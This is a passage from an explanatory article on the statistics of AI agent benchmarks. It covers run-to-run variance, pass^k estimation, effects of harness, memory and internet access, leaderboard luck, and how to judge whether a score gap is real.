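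The agentic tasks cause about two-thirds of A's variance, so extra tasks would be most useful there. The true error is probably a little larger than the table shows, because BFCL gives its 200 search questions half of the agentic weight. This raises A's error to about 1.0 if the model does equally well on search and memory.

### The same agent, run again

An agent's score can change on a second run of the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models with two harnesses and two randomness settings on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 trajectories in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was typically 1.5 points.

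Differences between runs can start very early. In two runs on a Django task, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. One run then continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" and the other with a plan to "check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

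Both runs used a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words, but rounding differences and the way servers group requests still change the output. A low temperature can also change how well the agent performs. The coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, using the same harness. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

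Results on a single long task can vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model attempted the same task three times from an identical starting state, and its scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1.

Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but only up to a point. Miller works through an example in which the agent's chance of success varies evenly across tasks, from 0 to 100%. For a benchmark with 50 such tasks, the standard error would be:

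| Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 points |
| 2 | 5.8 points |
| 4 | 5.0 points |
| Unlimited | 4.1 points |

The remaining 4.1 points of error come from the choice of tasks, and only more tasks can reduce them. Counting four runs of 50 tasks as 200 separate tasks would give an error of 3.5 points, which is too small. The right method is to average each task's runs, then calculate the error across the 50 averages.

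Extra runs help more when comparing two models than when scoring one, because comparing them on the same tasks already removes much of the noise from the choice of tasks. Wang found that the remaining noise usually comes mostly from the runs. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the gap between a typical pair of models would need to be about 8 points to be distinguishable from noise with one run each, but only 2–4 points after averaging many runs.

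Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs per agent would give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures don't account for the choice of tasks, so even 36 runs would only show which agent is better at those particular 500 tasks.

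### Succeeding every time

An average over several runs doesn't show whether an agent can repeat its successes. An airline may prefer an agent that reliably handles most requests to one that handles any request some of the time. That is what pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all of $k$ attempts, captures. Yao and colleagues estimate it for each task and then average over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

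$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The estimate of pass^$k$ is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. Suppose the agent completes the rebooking in six of eight attempts. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight attempts, and 20 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or 36%. Cubing the observed success rate would give 42%. That method overestimates pass^3 on average, because cubing raises the estimate more after a lucky set of attempts than it lowers it after an equally unlucky one.

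The overall success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^5 of 50%, while an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has the same success rate but a pass^5 of only 3%. Real agents are usually somewhere in between. With the simpler of Bjarnason and colleagues' two harnesses, the coding model Devstral-2 had a success rate of 63.5% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^5 would have been about 10%.

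The Holistic Agent Leaderboard measures outcome consistency. For a task with success rate $p$ over repeated runs, it is $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half the runs succeed. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, and their average scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, so older scores aren't comparable.

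The tracker's figures for the 26 sound airline tasks in τ-bench show how much is still left to chance. GPT-5.5 has a success rate of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The older GPT-5.2 has 60.3% and 0.795, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. These numbers fit three runs per task, although *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes five. With three runs, they imply the following:

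| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with the same result every time | 21 of 26 | 20 of 26 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 5 of 26 | 6 of 26 |
| Success rate | 79.5% | 60.3% |
| pass^3 | 69% or 73% | 46% or 50% |

So GPT-5.5 solves many more tasks but is barely more consistent. An agent can also score high on outcome consistency by failing reliably. The tracker's weakest agent, with an accuracy of 16.7%, scores 0.80. Pass^k is therefore more useful for an airline.

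Even the 19-point gap in success rate is less certain than it looks, because with only 26 tasks its standard error is about 11 points if the two scores come from separate tests. A paired comparison might well show a clear difference, but that requires each task's results.

Consistency also depends on the kind of task. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5* page gives the model an overall consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA's more open-ended tasks. This score also covers the model's steps and its use of resources.

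### Differences that don't come from the model

The harness can matter more than the model. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with Bjarnason and colleagues' own simple harness, but 34.9% with the other harness, R2E-Gym. That 29-point difference is larger than most gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. A comparison can therefore be misleading, even with thousands of tasks, if one lab has tuned the harness for its own model. Researchers at Princeton University report on their *HAL* site that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results when they switched from their own harness to one based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

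Computer memory has a smaller but measurable effect. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory.

Part of that gain came from fewer crashes. When the limit rose to three times the recommended level, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate didn't clearly change, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because agents could now solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. On a statistics task, for example, some models began by installing a large set of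 software packages, which used up the memory under a strict limit. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less. The memory limit therefore affects both how high the scores are and which models do well.

On 227 SWE-bench tasks, with ten runs each, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Time limits can also affect scores, and Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but they didn't measure either effect. They recommend scepticism about any lead under 3 points unless both agents had the same documented set-up.

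Internet access can have a much larger effect. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested two models on SWE-bench Pro with and without access to the web and the projects' later history, where an agent can find the original fix. Without access, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, so Opus's lead grew from 12 points to 19.

Small changes to the instructions can also affect scores. In the Princeton researchers' tests, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy when another model reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. In τ-bench, the simulated customer may also phrase a request differently in each run. Pass^k includes this variation because Yao and colleagues wanted agents to cope with it, so a drop in pass^k can come from the customer's phrasing as well as from an inconsistent agent. A comparison between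 two agents is fair only if both are tested with the same customer model.

Sometimes evaluators can't run every task. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. If a model scored 70% on those 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

An ordinary standard error includes none of these effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found standard errors from typical language model evaluations to be 40–60% too small. At that rate, a published standard error of 2 points should be 3.3 to 5 points.

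### Luck at the top of the table

The top entry on a long leaderboard has probably been lucky as well as good. Suppose 20 equally good agents, each with a true success rate of 60%, attempt the same 500 tasks once. Under Wang's rule, the highest scorer would on average be about 3 points above the group's mean and the lowest about 3 points below, a gap of about 6 points produced by chance alone.

Reporting the best of several runs has the same effect. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' combinations, the average of ten runs was 23.9% and the best run scored 26.4%, so a developer who published only the best run would gain 2.5 points. Rerunning the top agents and counting only the new runs removes this kind of luck. An agent can also be lucky that the benchmark's tasks suit it, and removing that luck requires new tasks.

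Readers who compare many pairs will also find false differences. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, nine or ten pairs will appear to differ even when all the agents are equal. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. When the leader is compared with 19 rivals on 500 tasks, the correction raises the necessary gap from 4.3 points to 6.6. It is strict, and a reader who chose one pair before seeing the results doesn't need it. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that compares many models on many benchmarks and includes such corrections.

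Unlike a numbered list, rank ranges show ties between agents. An agent's best possible rank is one more than the number of agents clearly better than it, and its worst is the total number of agents minus the number clearly worse than it.

Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard has 26 entries, all for models from 2025 or earlier. Each entry is a single run on the original 50 tasks, about half of which had faults. With so few tasks, the gap between two entries has an error of about 7 points by Wang's rule, so only a lead of 14 points or more is clear.

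| Entry | Score | Listed rank | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini High | 56% | 1 | 1–13 |
| GPT-5 Medium | 48% | 8 | 1–16 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 High | 32% | 17 | 9–22 |

The benchmark can separate good entries from bad ones but can't identify the best, because the first 13 are effectively tied. With a Bonferroni correction for the leader's 25 comparisons, the first 16 are tied. Some models appear twice, apparently with different harnesses, and o4-mini High is also in 24th place with 18%.

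### How to read a gap

1. Check that both scores come from the same version of the tasks and grader, with the same harness, time and memory limits, and internet access. If they don't, the gap may have nothing to do with the models.
2. Find the standard error of the gap. Use a paired comparison if the results for each task are available, group tasks that share a template, and average repeated runs first. If only the scores are available, one model's own standard error is a reasonable estimate for a single run. For a composite, combine the errors using the squared weights.
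3. Add and subtract two standard errors to get a range for the true gap. Make the range wider if the pair stood out among many.
4. Decide how large a gap would matter in practice, preferably before looking at the scores, and compare the range with that threshold.

The threshold depends on the use. For an airline with 100,000 rebookings a month, one percentage point is 1,000 customers, which may justify changing models. A developer who checks every result might not notice a difference of 3 points, and could reasonably choose the cheaper model. With a threshold of 3 points, the possible results look like this:

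| Range for A's lead | Is A detectably better? | Is the difference large enough to matter? |
|---|---|---|
| +4 to +8 points | Yes | Yes |
| +0.5 to +1.5 points | Yes | No |
| +1 to +6 points | Yes | Unknown |
| −1 to +1 points | No | No |
| −0.6 to +5.4 points | No | Unknown |

The last row is the earlier comparison on 500 tasks. Reporting it as a tie would be a mistake, because A could still be 5 points better. The developer could run both models several more times on the same tasks, or choose on price.
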